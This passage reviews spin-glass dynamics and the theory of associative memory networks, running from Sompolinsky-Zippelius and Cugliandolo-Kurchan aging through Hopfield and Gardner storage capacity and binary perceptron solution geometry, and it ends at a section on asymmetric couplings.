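Paul Martin, Eric Siggia and Harvey Rose put the response field into their 1973 theory more or less by hand, as Hertz, Roudi and Sollich recount in *Path integral methods for the dynamics of stochastic and disordered systems* (2016). A few years later, De Dominicis, Luca Peliti and Hans-Karl Janssen showed that it follows from the probability of a path.

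At $\psi=0$ the functional is the total probability, so $Z[0,h]=1$ for every push, every force and every draw of random couplings. In equilibrium, the magnetisation is a derivative of $\log Z$, which equals a derivative of $Z$ divided by $Z$, and this denominator changes from sample to sample. In the dynamical theory the denominator is always 1, so the average of a correlation over samples is a derivative of $\overline Z$. Replicas are unnecessary because there is no logarithm to average.

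A useful consequence is that any average of response fields alone is zero, because it is a derivative of the constant 1 with respect to $h$. As Sompolinsky and Zippelius acknowledged, the disadvantage is that one must solve a complete dynamical problem even to find equilibrium properties.

### One spin in place of many

Spins that jump between +1 and −1 do not obey a differential equation. Sompolinsky and Zippelius therefore used soft spins, which can take any real value but have a potential $V(s)$ that favours two values. With $V(s)=a(s^2-1)^2$, for instance, the ordinary two-state spins return as $a$ goes to infinity. Each soft spin obeys

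$$\frac{ds_i}{dt}=-V'(s_i)+\sum_jJ_{ij}s_j+h_i(t)+\zeta_i(t).$$

In the generating functional the couplings appear only in the factor $\exp\big(i\sum_{i\neq j}J_{ij}A_{ij}\big)$, where $A_{ij}=\int dt\,\hat s_i(t)s_j(t)$. Sompolinsky and Zippelius set $J_{ij}=J_{ji}$ at this point. The calculation is no harder for couplings with a general symmetry parameter $\rho$, and the average over one pair of Gaussian couplings is

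$$\overline{e^{i(J_{ij}A_{ij}+J_{ji}A_{ji})}}=\exp\Big[-\frac{1}{2N}\big(A_{ij}^2+A_{ji}^2+2\rho\,A_{ij}A_{ji}\big)\Big].$$

The random couplings have gone, and different moments of a single system now interact, much as different copies interact in the replica calculation. The first two terms contain the product of $\hat s_i(t)\hat s_i(t')$ and $s_j(t)s_j(t')$. In a large system the sum over $j$ can be replaced by its average, $C(t,t')$, which leaves

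$$-\frac12\int\!\!\int dt\,dt'\,\hat s(t)\,C(t,t')\,\hat s(t')$$

for each spin. Gaussian noise with covariance $C$ would produce exactly this term. The third term pairs $\hat s_i(t)s_i(t')$ with $s_j(t)\hat s_j(t')$, and the average of the second product is $-iR(t,t')$. It acts like a force $\rho\int R(t,t')\,s(t')\,dt'$. All $N$ equations thus reduce to one:

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=-V'(s)+\rho\int_0^tR(t,t')\,s(t')\,dt'+\xi(t)+h(t),$$

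$$\langle\xi(t)\xi(t')\rangle=2T\,\delta(t-t')+C(t,t').$$

For $\rho=1$ this is the Sompolinsky-Zippelius equation, apart from a choice of units. The unknowns $C$ and $R$ must equal the correlation and response of the spin $s$ that the equation itself describes. Mathematicians later proved results of this kind, beginning with Ben Arous and Guionnet, who proved a theorem for independent Gaussian couplings. *Universality for Langevin-like spin glass dynamics* (Dembo, Lubetzky and Zeitouni, 2019) extended that theorem to other distributions.

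The memory term is the reaction term of the TAP equations spread out over time. A spin's effect on its neighbours at time $t'$ feeds back to it at time $t$, with total strength $\sum_jJ_{ij}J_{ji}=\rho$ in a large system. When $J_{ij}$ and $J_{ji}$ are independent, $\rho=0$ and only the noise remains. Cugliandolo, Kurchan and colleagues (1996), in *Glassy behaviour in disordered systems with non-relaxational dynamics*, found the same proportionality to $\rho$ in models where more than two spins interact at once.

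In equilibrium with $\rho=1$, the noise and the memory term satisfy the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, so the other spins act as a heat bath at temperature $T$. For any other $\rho$, the noise is the same function of $C$, but the memory term is too weak or has the wrong sign, so the two no longer satisfy the theorem.

In their derivation, Sompolinsky and Zippelius rejected solutions of the large-$N$ equations in which the average of two response fields is not zero. These solutions would let a spin respond to a push before it happened, and would make $\overline Z$ exponentially large instead of 1. Sompolinsky and Zippelius suspected that the rejected solutions were related to the exponentially many solutions of the TAP equations, but they had not finished the stability analysis that would settle this.

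### Frozen spins break the fluctuation-dissipation theorem

Above the transition, the equation describes ordinary relaxation that slows on cooling. The memory term feeds each slow response back into itself, so the relaxation time is proportional to $1/(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the factor that multiplies the mean squared difference between two copies on each pass through the couplings. The relaxation time diverges at $T=1$, where $\alpha$ reaches 1. The dynamics are thus stable under the same condition that de Almeida and Thouless found for the replica-symmetric solution, although the derivation uses no replicas.

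Below the transition, $C$ levels off at a value $q$ instead of decaying to zero. Part of the noise $\xi$ is then constant in time and acts as a static random field of variance $q$. If the rest of the correlation and the response obey the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, the spin comes to equilibrium in this field, and $q$ satisfies the replica-symmetric equation. The solution of that equation has $\alpha>1$, which makes the relaxation rate negative. Sompolinsky and Zippelius concluded that any stable solution must violate the theorem below the transition.

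In their solution the theorem still holds on finite time scales, but the total response to a steady field, per unit field, is $\beta(1-q+\Delta)$, where the $\Delta$ term never appears in a finite time. They attributed $\Delta$ to the many low-lying states of a spin glass. On finite time scales the spins respond within one state. Over much longer times they can also cross barriers into other states, and the height of these barriers goes to infinity with $N$.

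If the frozen state is marginal ($\alpha=1$), correlations approach their plateau as a power of time, $t^{-\nu}$, rather than exponentially. In *Dynamic Theory of the Spin-Glass Phase* (1981), Sompolinsky and Zippelius found $\nu\approx\frac12-\frac1\pi(1-T)$ just below the transition, whereas earlier theories had $\nu=\frac12$ at every temperature. Simulations available in 1982 gave $\nu$ of about 0.5 between half the transition temperature and the transition, but were too imprecise to decide between the two predictions.

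### Time scales that grow with the system

The value of $\Delta$ posed a problem because the equations contain the product of the frozen correlation and the additional response. In an infinite system both sit exactly at zero frequency, so their product has no definite value. The value to use depends on which of the two would relax first in a large but finite system. If the additional response takes far longer to build up than the correlation takes to decay, the equations give the replica-symmetric solution again. The opposite assumption gives a solution that Hans-Jürgen Sommers had found in 1978, which has odd properties at low temperature.

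Sompolinsky proposed in *Time-dependent order parameters in spin-glasses* (1981) that there is a whole hierarchy of relaxation times $t_x$, with labels $x$ from 1 for the shortest to 0 for the longest. All of them go to infinity with $N$, but the longer ones do so infinitely faster. The function $q(x)$ is the correlation that remains after a time $t_x$. It falls from $q(1)$ to zero as the system crosses higher and higher barriers, while the response rises:

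$$\chi(x)=\int_0^{t_x}R(t)\,dt=\frac1T\big[1-q(1)+\Delta(x)\big],\qquad \frac{d\Delta}{dx}=-x\,\frac{dq}{dx}.$$

The second equation is the crucial assumption. Under the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, a loss of correlation $dq$ adds $dq/T$ to the response, but on the time scale $t_x$ it adds only $x\,dq/T$. With this relation, $q(x)$ satisfies Parisi's equations, and the total response is $\chi(0)=\frac1T\big[1-\int_0^1q(x)\,dx\big]$. This is the larger magnetisation per unit field that the average overlap gives in the replica theory, and it does not depend on temperature.

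The agreement was impressive, but it was not an independent derivation of Parisi's result, because the relation between $\Delta$ and $q$ had no separate justification. Houghton and colleagues (1983), in *Role of initial conditions in spin glass dynamics*, raised a more basic objection. If a system cannot cross its barriers, its later behavior always depends on where it started, so computing an equilibrium correlation requires averaging over starting states with their Boltzmann probabilities. Those probabilities contain $1/Z$, where $Z$ is the equilibrium partition function. Because $Z$ varies with the couplings, averaging over the couplings requires replicas after all.

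Franz and Mézard (1994), in *On mean field glassy dynamics out of equilibrium*, pointed to two more weaknesses. The times $t_x$ are finite only if $N$ is finite, but the single-spin equation holds only for infinite $N$. The equations also stay the same if one stretches or compresses the time scales arbitrarily, so they determine the order of events but not how long they take. Franz and Mézard saw the picture more as an intuitive description of replica algebra than as real dynamics.

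Crisanti and Leuzzi described another problem in *On Equilibrium Dynamics of Spin-Glass Systems*, where they tested Sompolinsky's theory on a model whose equilibrium properties they could calculate exactly. For any finite number of time scales, his long-time solution differs from Parisi's and is unstable. They traced the instability to his assumption that the whole magnetisation takes part in the additional response on each scale. The difference vanishes only when the number of scales becomes infinite, as it does in the SK model.

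### Aging in the spherical p-spin model

Leticia Cugliandolo and Jorge Kurchan avoided these difficulties in 1993 by dropping the assumption of equilibrium. In *Analytical Solution of the Off-Equilibrium Dynamics of a Long Range Spin-Glass Model*, they treated the system as infinite from the start, began in an arbitrary configuration at time zero, and studied long but finite times. This setup is closer to an experiment, where a sample has a definite age and no time to cross infinitely high barriers.

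They chose the spherical $p$-spin model, in which the spins interact in groups of $p\geq3$:

$$H=-\sum_{i<j<\dots<l}J_{ij\dots l}\,s_is_j\cdots s_l,\qquad \sum_is_i^2=N.$$

The couplings are independent Gaussian numbers of variance $p!/(2N^{p-1})$. The spins are real numbers with no limit on any one of them, only on the sum of their squares. This makes the single-spin equation linear in $s$, with a restoring force $-z(t)s$ that keeps the sum fixed. Multiplying a linear equation by $s(t')$ and averaging gives equations that contain only $C$ and $R$. For $t>t'$ they are

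$$\frac{\partial C(t,t')}{\partial t}=-z(t)C(t,t')+\frac p2\int_0^{t'}\!C^{p-1}(t,u)R(t',u)\,du+\frac{p(p-1)}2\int_0^t\!C^{p-2}(t,u)R(t,u)C(u,t')\,du,$$

$$\frac{\partial R(t,t')}{\partial t}=-z(t)R(t,t')+\frac{p(p-1)}2\int_{t'}^t\!C^{p-2}(t,u)R(t,u)R(u,t')\,du,$$

with $C(t,t)=1$, $R=1$ immediately after a push, and $z(t)=T+\frac{p^2}2\int_0^tC^{p-1}(t,u)R(t,u)\,du$. The powers of $C$ appear because the force on a spin is a product of $p-1$ other spins. In both equations, the last integral is the memory term. The right-hand sides involve only the past, so a computer can solve the equations step by step. In the SK model, by contrast, the nonlinear force $V'(s)$ produces averages of higher powers of $s$, and the equations do not close.

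At low temperature the solution has two stages. While $t-t'$ is much smaller than the age of the system, $C$ depends only on $t-t'$ and falls from 1 to a plateau $q$, and the fluctuation-dissipation theorem holds. When $t-t'$ becomes comparable with the age,

$$C(t,t')=q\left(\frac{t'}{t}\right)^{\gamma},\qquad 0<\gamma<1.$$

In this behavior, called aging, a system that has waited 1,000 units of time needs another 1,000 for $C$ to fall from $q$ to $q/2^\gamma$, and one that has waited 10,000 needs another 10,000. The system eventually loses its correlation with every earlier configuration, so no state traps it forever, but the loss takes longer the older the system is. Jean-Philippe Bouchaud had called this behavior weak ergodicity breaking, because the system neither settles in one state nor explores its states at a steady rate.

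Substituting these two stages into the equation for $R$ fixes the plateau. A slow response can exist only if

$$\frac{p(p-1)}{2T^2}\,q^{p-2}(1-q)^2=1,$$

where the larger solution for $q$ is the relevant one. Altieri, Biroli and Cammarota (2020), in *Dynamical Mean-Field Theory and Aging Dynamics*, show that this is the condition for a marginal state, the counterpart of $\alpha=1$ in the SK model.

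The slow part of the solution also obeys a modified fluctuation-dissipation relation:

$$R(t,t')=\frac XT\,\frac{\partial C(t,t')}{\partial t'},\qquad X=\frac{(p-2)(1-q)}{q}.$$

During the fast stage, $X=1$ and the ordinary fluctuation-dissipation theorem holds. For $p=3$ and $T=0.2$, the formulas give $q\approx0.88$ and $X\approx0.14$. The slow rearrangements then respond as if the temperature were $T/X\approx1.4$, about seven times the actual one. Altieri and colleagues call $T/X$ the effective temperature. On heating, $X$ rises to 1 at $T\approx0.61$, where aging stops. This temperature is above the equilibrium transition, so on cooling, the system falls out of equilibrium before it reaches the transition that equilibrium theory predicts.

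The ratio can be measured by switching on a small steady field at time $t'$ and comparing the resulting magnetisation with the correlation. Per unit field, the magnetisation is

$$\chi(t,t')=\begin{cases}(1-C)/T & \text{for } C>q,\\[2pt] \big[1-q+X(q-C)\big]/T & \text{for } C<q.\end{cases}$$

A graph of $\chi$ against $C$ consists of two straight lines that meet at $C = q$. The second line reflects a weak but long memory, in which the response to a single push in the distant past fades like $1/t$, but a field that has been on for a time of order $t$ has a lasting effect.

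### The threshold energy

Cugliandolo and Kurchan's solution also shows where the system ends up. As $t$ grows, the energy per spin approaches $-\frac1{2T}\big[1-(1-X)q^p\big]$. At low temperature this tends to

$$E_{\mathrm{th}}=-\sqrt{\frac{2(p-1)}p},$$

which is about −1.155 for $p=3$. The lowest energy of the model is about −1.172, so the system never reaches it. *The Threshold Energy of Low Temperature Langevin Dynamics* (2023) proves the formula for $E_{\mathrm{th}}$ in the low-temperature limit.

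Cugliandolo and Kurchan derived $E_{\mathrm{th}}$ without using the energy landscape, but it also marks a change in the landscape's stationary points. Below $E_{\mathrm{th}}$, typical stationary points are minima, separated by barriers of height proportional to $N$. Their smallest curvature is proportional to their depth below the threshold. Above $E_{\mathrm{th}}$, the stationary points are saddles, which have downhill directions. As an infinite system descends, fewer directions lead downhill, and it keeps moving just above the threshold, ever more slowly. Cugliandolo and colleagues add that a finite system eventually gets below the threshold and still ages, because the traps it reaches become deeper.

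The SK model behaves differently because all its low-lying states are marginal, and it has no deep, well-separated minima of this kind. In the solution of Altieri and colleagues, its energy tends to the equilibrium value and it ages on infinitely many time scales, each with its own ratio $X$. If $X$ on each scale equals Parisi's $x$, the modified fluctuation-dissipation relation becomes Sompolinsky's relation between $\Delta$ and $q$. His equations thus describe aging in an infinite system, with the system's age replacing its size in the role he had given it. This resolves Franz and Mézard's objection about finite $N$ but leaves open how fast an equilibrium system crosses its barriers.

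Franz and Mézard had already found numerical support in a related model, a particle that moves through a random potential in infinitely many dimensions. The model's equations for $C$ and $R$ contain no replicas and no time scales that depend on $N$. Franz and Mézard solved them up to times of about 1,000. Below the transition, the energy approached the value from Parisi's full solution, and the fast part of the correlation had the plateau that the solution predicts.

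It is less certain how general this theory of aging is. Altieri and colleagues cite models that mix interactions of different $p$, in which a system cooled from a finite temperature approaches marginal states away from the threshold and so retains some memory of its start. They also cite simulations of spin glasses with few neighbours per spin, in which weak ergodicity breaking seemed to fail. For the pure spherical model, the 1993 solution depends on symmetric couplings ($\rho=1$). Later work found that an infinite system started at random stops aging once the couplings are asymmetric enough.

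## Replicas applied to symmetric memory networks, from 1982

The replica method calculates equilibrium properties, so it needs an energy function. In 1982 John Hopfield described a neural network that has an energy function and can store memories. Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky solved this model in 1985, using nearly the same method that Sherrington and Kirkpatrick had used for magnets. Elizabeth Gardner then used replicas to study the inverse problem of which couplings a network needs to store memories.

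### Hopfield's network

In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) proposed a memory that retrieves an item from part of its content, just as a surname and a year may be enough to identify a physics paper. Each item is a stable state of a network. If the network starts in an incomplete or faulty version of an item, its dynamics restore the item.

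Write the items as $p$ patterns $\xi^1,\dots,\xi^p$, each a list of $N$ random signs. The couplings are

$$J_{ij}=\frac1N\sum_{\mu=1}^p\xi_i^\mu\xi_j^\mu,\qquad J_{ii}=0.$$

Physicists call this rule Hebbian, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who suggested in 1949 that activity patterns strengthen the connections that support them. Each pattern adds $1/N$ to the coupling between two neurons if they agree in it and subtracts $1/N$ if they disagree. The neurons update one at a time in random order, each taking the sign of its field $\sum_jJ_{ij}s_j$. Because the couplings are symmetric, no update raises the spin-glass energy, and the network settles in a local minimum.

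With a single pattern there is no frustration, since the pattern satisfies every coupling. More patterns bring conflicts. Each coupling is then a sum of $p$ random signs divided by $N$, and when $p$ is much larger than $N$ the network behaves like the SK model. The load $\alpha=p/N$ therefore takes the network from an ordinary magnet in disguise to a spin glass. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the factor of the same name in the stability condition for the SK model.)

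To see what limits storage, put the network in pattern 1. For large $N$, the field on neuron $i$ is

$$h_i=\xi_i^1+\frac1N\sum_{\mu=2}^p\sum_{j\neq i}\xi_i^\mu\xi_j^\mu\xi_j^1 .$$

The first term is the signal, which holds the neuron in its correct state. The second is crosstalk from the other patterns, a sum of about $pN$ random signs divided by $N$, so it is roughly Gaussian with variance $\alpha$. The neuron flips if the crosstalk opposes the signal and is larger. This happens with probability $H(1/\sqrt\alpha)$, where $H(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $x$. The flip probability is about 0.0008 at $\alpha=0.1$ and 0.013 at $\alpha=0.2$.

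For a large network to hold a typical pattern with no errors, $N$ times this probability must be small. That requires $p<N/(2\ln N)$, or about 540 patterns for 10,000 neurons. If a few errors are acceptable, the estimate gives no definite limit, because the error rate grows smoothly with the load. The estimate also covers only one step, and the neurons that flip change the fields on all the others.

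Hopfield simulated networks of 30 and 100 neurons. With 100 neurons and 5 patterns, the patterns were almost always stable. With 15 patterns, about half of them evolved to stable states with fewer than five errors, and the rest evolved to quite different states. He put the limit at about $0.15N$ patterns for $N$ neurons. His neurons had states 0 and 1, which doubles the variance of the crosstalk relative to the square of the signal. His figure is therefore not strictly comparable with the later theory for neurons with states ±1.

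### The equations of Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky

Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, averaged $\log Z$ over the random patterns with replicas. What the SK model lacks is the possibility that a state resembles one of the patterns, so they needed three order parameters:

- $m=\frac1N\sum_i\xi_i^1\langle s_i\rangle$ is the overlap with the pattern that the network is recalling.
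- $q$ is the average of $\langle s_i\rangle^2$, as in the SK model.
- $r$ is the sum of the squared overlaps with all the other patterns, divided by $\alpha$. Each of these overlaps is only of order $1/\sqrt N$, but there are about $\alpha N$ of them.

If all pairs of copies have the same overlap, the saddle point gives

$$m=\mathbb E_z\tanh\beta(m+\sqrt{\alpha r}\,z),\qquad q=\mathbb E_z\tanh^2\beta(m+\sqrt{\alpha r}\,z),\qquad r=\frac{q}{[1-\beta(1-q)]^2}.$$

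These are the equations of the SK model with a signal $m$ added and $\alpha r$ in place of $q$ as the variance of the random field. The equation for $r$ describes feedback. If the state has a small chance overlap $m_0$ with a pattern that the network is not recalling, that pattern adds a weak field in its own direction to every neuron. The average response of a neuron to a field is $C=\beta(1-q)$, so the total overlap $m'$ satisfies $m'=m_0+Cm'$, which gives $m'=m_0/(1-C)$. The mean square of $m_0$ is $q/N$, and summing the mean square of $m'$ over the patterns gives the formula for $r$.

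At zero temperature, the three equations reduce to one for $y=m/\sqrt{2\alpha r}$, with $m=\mathrm{erf}(y)$:

$$\frac{\mathrm{erf}(y)}{y}-\frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\,e^{-y^2}=\sqrt{2\alpha}.$$

The left side starts at zero, rises to a maximum of about 0.525 at $y\approx1.51$, then falls. If $\sqrt{2\alpha}$ is above this maximum, the only solution is $m=0$. The limit is therefore $\alpha_c=0.525^2/2\approx0.138$. Below this limit, the equation has two solutions with $m>0$, and the one with the larger $m$ is the stable memory state.

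At the limit, $m=0.967$, so about 1.6% of the neurons are wrong (Amit and colleagues give 1.5%). The one-step estimate at the same load was 0.35%. The difference comes from the feedback, which raises the standard deviation of the crosstalk from 0.37 to 0.45. Just above the limit the memory state disappears, so recall goes from nearly perfect to useless without passing through moderate errors.

Simulations showed a less complete loss. The three physicists' longer paper, *Statistical mechanics of neural networks near saturation* (1987), reports that the final state keeps some overlap with the stored pattern even above $\alpha_c$, though it has too many errors to be useful. This is partly because a simulation at zero temperature stops at any state that no single flip can improve. With a little noise, such states decay much faster than true memory states, which are surrounded by energy barriers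 proportional to $N$.

### Memories as local minima

Spin-glass states, which have no appreciable overlap with any one pattern, exist at every load. What else exists at zero temperature depends on $\alpha$:

- Between about 0.05 and 0.138, the memory states are local minima, but the spin-glass states have lower energy.
- Below about 0.05, the memory states have the lowest energy.
- Below about 0.03, there are also stable mixtures of several patterns. At very low load, for example, each neuron can take the majority sign of three patterns, which gives an overlap of 1/2 with each.

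At $\alpha=0.1$ the formulas give an energy per neuron of about −0.57 for the spin-glass states and −0.50 for the memory states. A calculation of a magnet's equilibrium would keep only the lower value. But according to Sompolinsky's 1988 article, a memory state need not be the true equilibrium, as long as it is a robust local minimum that the network reaches from a wide range of starting states. The barriers around a memory state grow with $N$, so a large network that starts there stays there for practical purposes. Amit and colleagues therefore looked for saddle points that are stable to small changes in $m$, whether or not they had the lowest free energy.

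Noise reduces the range of loads at which memory works. As the temperature falls, the spin-glass phase appears at $T=1+\sqrt\alpha$, and the memory states appear only at a lower temperature, which decreases from 1 as the load $\alpha$ grows from zero. But some noise can help by destabilizing the mixtures. If the number of patterns stays finite as $N$ grows, the mixtures are stable only below $T=0.46$, whereas the memories survive up to $T=1$.

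The assumption of equal overlaps fails at zero temperature here too, but the resulting error is small. At $\alpha_c$ the calculated entropy per neuron is about −0.0014 in the memory states, compared with −0.07 in the spin-glass states and −0.16 in the SK model. In a memory state, a strong field holds nearly every neuron in place, so small differences between two copies can grow through only a few neurons. Amit and colleagues expected replica symmetry breaking to raise the limit only slightly above 0.138.

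### Gardner's volume of couplings

Hebb's rule is only one way to choose the couplings. In 1987 and 1988, Gardner calculated how many patterns the best possible couplings could store. *The space of interactions in neural networks* (Mézard, 1989) explains how Gardner exchanged the roles of the variables, treating the patterns as frozen disorder and letting the couplings vary as spins do in a magnet.

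A pattern is a fixed point if every neuron's field has the right sign. With the couplings into each neuron scaled so that $\sum_jJ_{ij}^2=N$, the condition is

$$\Delta_i^\mu=\frac{\xi_i^\mu}{\sqrt N}\sum_jJ_{ij}\xi_j^\mu>\kappa .$$

Setting the margin $\kappa$ to zero requires only that the stored patterns be stable. A larger margin lets the network correct more errors in its starting state. If $J_{ij}$ and $J_{ji}$ may differ, the conditions for one neuron involve only its own incoming couplings, and the problem splits into $N$ separate ones. Each is the problem of finding the couplings of a perceptron, a single neuron that sorts inputs into two classes.

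A network with these couplings is generally not symmetric, so its activity may have no energy function. The replica method still applies, because the variables are now the couplings, and their energy is the number of patterns that violate the condition.

Gardner calculated the fraction $V$ of the sphere $\sum_jJ_j^2=N$ that stores all $p$ patterns. Mézard's version of the calculation uses the cavity method and adds one pattern at a time. Choose couplings at random from those that store the existing patterns, and let $q$ be the overlap of two such choices. The quantity $\Delta$ for a new pattern is then Gaussian with mean $\sqrt q\,z$ and variance $1-q$, so the new pattern leaves a fraction $H\big((\kappa-\sqrt q\,z)/\sqrt{1-q}\big)$ of the volume. The complete result is the stationary value over $q$ of

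$$\frac{\overline{\log V}}N=\frac12\log(1-q)+\frac{q}{2(1-q)}+\alpha\,\mathbb E_z\log H\!\left(\frac{\kappa-\sqrt q\,z}{\sqrt{1-q}}\right).$$

As patterns accumulate, the remaining couplings become more alike, and at the capacity $q$ reaches 1. There, $\log H(x)\approx-x^2/2$ for large positive $x$, and the terms that diverge as $1/(1-q)$ must cancel. This gives

$$\alpha_c(\kappa)=\left[\int_{-\kappa}^{\infty}(z+\kappa)^2\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz\right]^{-1}.$$

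For $\kappa=0$ the integral is 1/2, so the maximum is $2N$ random patterns, about 14 times as many as with Hebb's rule. A margin of $\kappa=1$ reduces the maximum to about $0.52N$.

Thomas Cover had obtained the capacity $2N$ in 1965 by counting. Each pattern cuts the space of couplings in half, and the cuts divide it into regions, one for every set of outputs that the neuron can produce. With two couplings and three patterns, three lines through the origin make six regions, so the neuron can produce six of the eight possible sets of outputs. With $N$ couplings and $2N$ patterns, it can produce exactly half of the possible sets. In a large system, this proportion drops sharply from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the number of patterns passes $2N$. Gardner's method gives the same capacity, and also gives the volume, the effect of a margin and the results for correlated patterns.

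Replica symmetry is exact in this problem for $\kappa\geq0$ because the allowed couplings form a convex region, which cannot break up into separate states. Mathematicians have used this convexity to prove the formula for the capacity.

### Couplings of plus or minus one

The set of solutions is no longer convex if each coupling can only be +1 or −1, as in a device that stores one bit per connection. Gardner and Bernard Derrida found that the replica-symmetric overlap $q$ then reaches 1 at $\alpha=4/\pi\approx1.27$. This is too high to be the capacity, which cannot exceed $\alpha=1$. There are $2^N$ possible sets of couplings, and each stores $p$ random patterns with probability $2^{-p}$, so the average number of solutions is $2^{N-p}$, which is less than one if $p>N$.

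Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, found where the calculation goes wrong. The replica-symmetric entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of solutions divided by $N$, is the stationary value over $q$ and $\psi$ of

$$-\frac{\psi(1-q)}2+\mathbb E_z\log2\cosh(\sqrt\psi\,z)+\alpha\,\mathbb E_z\log H\!\left(\frac{\sqrt q\,z}{\sqrt{1-q}}\right).$$

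The entropy reaches zero at $\alpha\approx0.83$, where $q$ is only about 0.56, so solutions disappear while they are still far apart. Above this $\alpha$, the equation that leads to 4/π gives a negative entropy.

Krauth and Mézard replaced the replica-symmetric assumption with one step of Parisi's construction, in which two copies are either identical or have the overlap $q$. Above $\alpha\approx0.83$, the system freezes at a positive temperature, where its entropy reaches zero. On further cooling, its energy stays at a constant positive value, so some patterns remain unlearned. The capacity is therefore the load at which the replica-symmetric entropy vanishes.

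They supported this with a geometric estimate. The $2^N$ allowed sets of couplings are the corners of a cube inscribed in Gardner's sphere. About one corner should still be a solution when the solutions cover a fraction $2^{-N}$ of the sphere. By Gardner's formula, this happens at $\alpha\approx0.85$, where the overlap is about 0.5.

Replica symmetry breaking lowers the capacity here by about a third, whereas in the SK model it changed the ground-state energy by less than 5%. The usual stability test does not detect the symmetry breaking, because the replica-symmetric solution stays locally stable up to $\alpha\approx1.015$.

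The predicted capacity of the Ising perceptron was not fully proved until 2026. The average number of solutions is a poor guide to the typical number, just as the average of $Z$ was in the SK model. Jian Ding and Nike Sun proved that the capacity is at least the predicted value, and *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (Huang, 2024) proved that it is no larger. Both proofs relied on inequalities checked only by ordinary numerical calculations. *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (Shmalo, 2026) verified these inequalities with computer arithmetic that tracks every rounding error, and showed that the capacity lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600.

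### Isolated solutions and dense regions

Solutions exist up to the capacity, but an algorithm still has to find one. Physicists had predicted that typical solutions with ±1 couplings are isolated. *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (Gong and Li, 2026) proved this for every load above zero. All but a vanishing fraction of the solutions have no other solution within $\delta N$ sign changes, where $\delta > 0$ is a constant that depends on the load.

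A typical solution only just stores some of its patterns. The sum $\sum_jJ_j\xi_j^\mu$ is typically about $\sqrt N$ in size, so it lies within a few units of zero for about $\sqrt N$ of the patterns. Flipping one coupling changes each sum by 2 and can easily make some of the smallest sums negative. The probability that all the patterns remain stored is about $e^{-c\sqrt N}$ for some constant $c$. For $k$ flips it is about $e^{-c\sqrt{kN}}$, which is small enough to outweigh the number of ways to choose the $k$ couplings as long as $k$ is a small enough fraction of $N$.

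Isolated solutions should be extremely hard to find. Zecchina and Perrupato compare the landscape to a golf course, and it also has exponentially many local minima that trap a simulation of thermal relaxation. Yet some simple learning algorithms do find solutions. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) points out that these tend not to be isolated, which suggests that a theory of typical solutions does not describe the ones the algorithms find.

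To look for solutions that are not isolated, theorists gave each solution $J$ the weight $\mathcal N(J,d)^y$, where $\mathcal N(J,d)$ is the number of solutions that differ from it in $dN$ couplings. At $y=0$ all solutions count equally, and the calculation describes the isolated ones. Raising $y$ gives more weight to solutions with many neighbours, and the replica method then gives the local entropy, $\frac1N\log\mathcal N(J,d)$, around them.

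According to the calculation, there are regions at every load below capacity where the local entropy is positive at small distances. Near the centres of these regions, the local entropy is almost as high as it would be without any patterns, so nearly every small change to the couplings gives another solution. Zecchina and Perrupato describe these regions as built around solutions with a large margin. Such a solution stores every pattern well above the threshold, so it remains a solution after many of its couplings are flipped.

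Gong and Li proved that the dense regions, where each solution has exponentially many others within $\delta N$ flips, contain only an exponentially small fraction of all solutions. Other mathematicians have proved that dense regions exist. According to *Rare dense solutions clusters in asymmetric binary perceptrons* (2025), there is a very large connected cluster at low loads and, under some technical assumptions, there are smaller ones at every load below capacity.

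The load at which algorithms must fail is less certain. Above $\alpha\approx0.77$, the local entropy no longer rises steadily with distance, and the replica-symmetric calculation becomes inconsistent. Zecchina and Perrupato report a conjecture that at this load the densest regions break into disconnected pieces and learning becomes hard for all efficient algorithms, although solutions exist up to 0.833. They describe a similar gap when a hidden set of ±1 couplings generates the correct outputs. Learning is then expected to become hard at about 1.1, and the hidden couplings become the only solution at about 1.25. In that problem, solutions in dense regions also predict the outputs for new inputs well.

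### States without trajectories

All these calculations describe thermal equilibrium, long-lived states or sets of solutions. None describes how the network moves from a starting state to a final one. The equations of Amit and colleagues show that a state close to the memory exists at $\alpha=0.1$, but not how much of a pattern the network needs to reach it, or how long recall takes. Hopfield had to use simulations to measure how close the starting state must be. In a network of 30 neurons with 5 patterns, a start within 5 flips of the nearest memory led to that memory more than 90% of the time, and a start 12 flips away did so about 20% of the time.

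The local entropy shows where solutions are plentiful without tracking the steps of any learning rule. Gardner's couplings make the stored patterns fixed points, but these couplings are generally asymmetric, so equilibrium theory cannot determine what the network does when it starts far from every stored pattern.

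## Asymmetric couplings destroy the spin-glass phase, 1986 to 1988

Real synapses are generally asymmetric, as are Gardner's optimal couplings. Zecchina and Perrupato still call the symmetry of Hopfield's model highly unrealistic physiologically. From 1986, several groups of physicists studied spin glasses and memory networks with partly asymmetric couplings. In the models they could solve, even slight asymmetry destroyed the spin-glass phase but did little harm to the memories.

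### What goes missing without symmetry

With asymmetric couplings, even two spins can lack an energy that falls at every flip. Suppose spin 2 tends to align with spin 1, and spin 1 tends to point opposite to spin 2. If both start up, spin 1 flips down, spin 2 follows, spin 1 flips back up, and spin 2 follows again. An energy that fell at each of these flips would have to be lower at the end than at the start, which is impossible because the pair has returned to its initial state.

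With thermal noise, the pair goes round forwards more often than backwards. This cannot happen in thermal equilibrium, where every transition is as frequent as its reverse. That condition, called detailed balance, gives a magnet its Boltzmann probabilities $e^{-\beta E}/Z$. According to Allahverdyan and Saakian, in *Spin-glass model with partially annealed asymmetric bonds*, no equally simple and general distribution exists without detailed balance, and the long-run probabilities depend on the details of the dynamics. The static replica calculation averages $\log Z$, so it cannot be used in this case.

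The dynamical path integral starts from the equation of motion instead, and it works for any value of the symmetry parameter $\rho$.

### Spin-glass states vanish, memories stay

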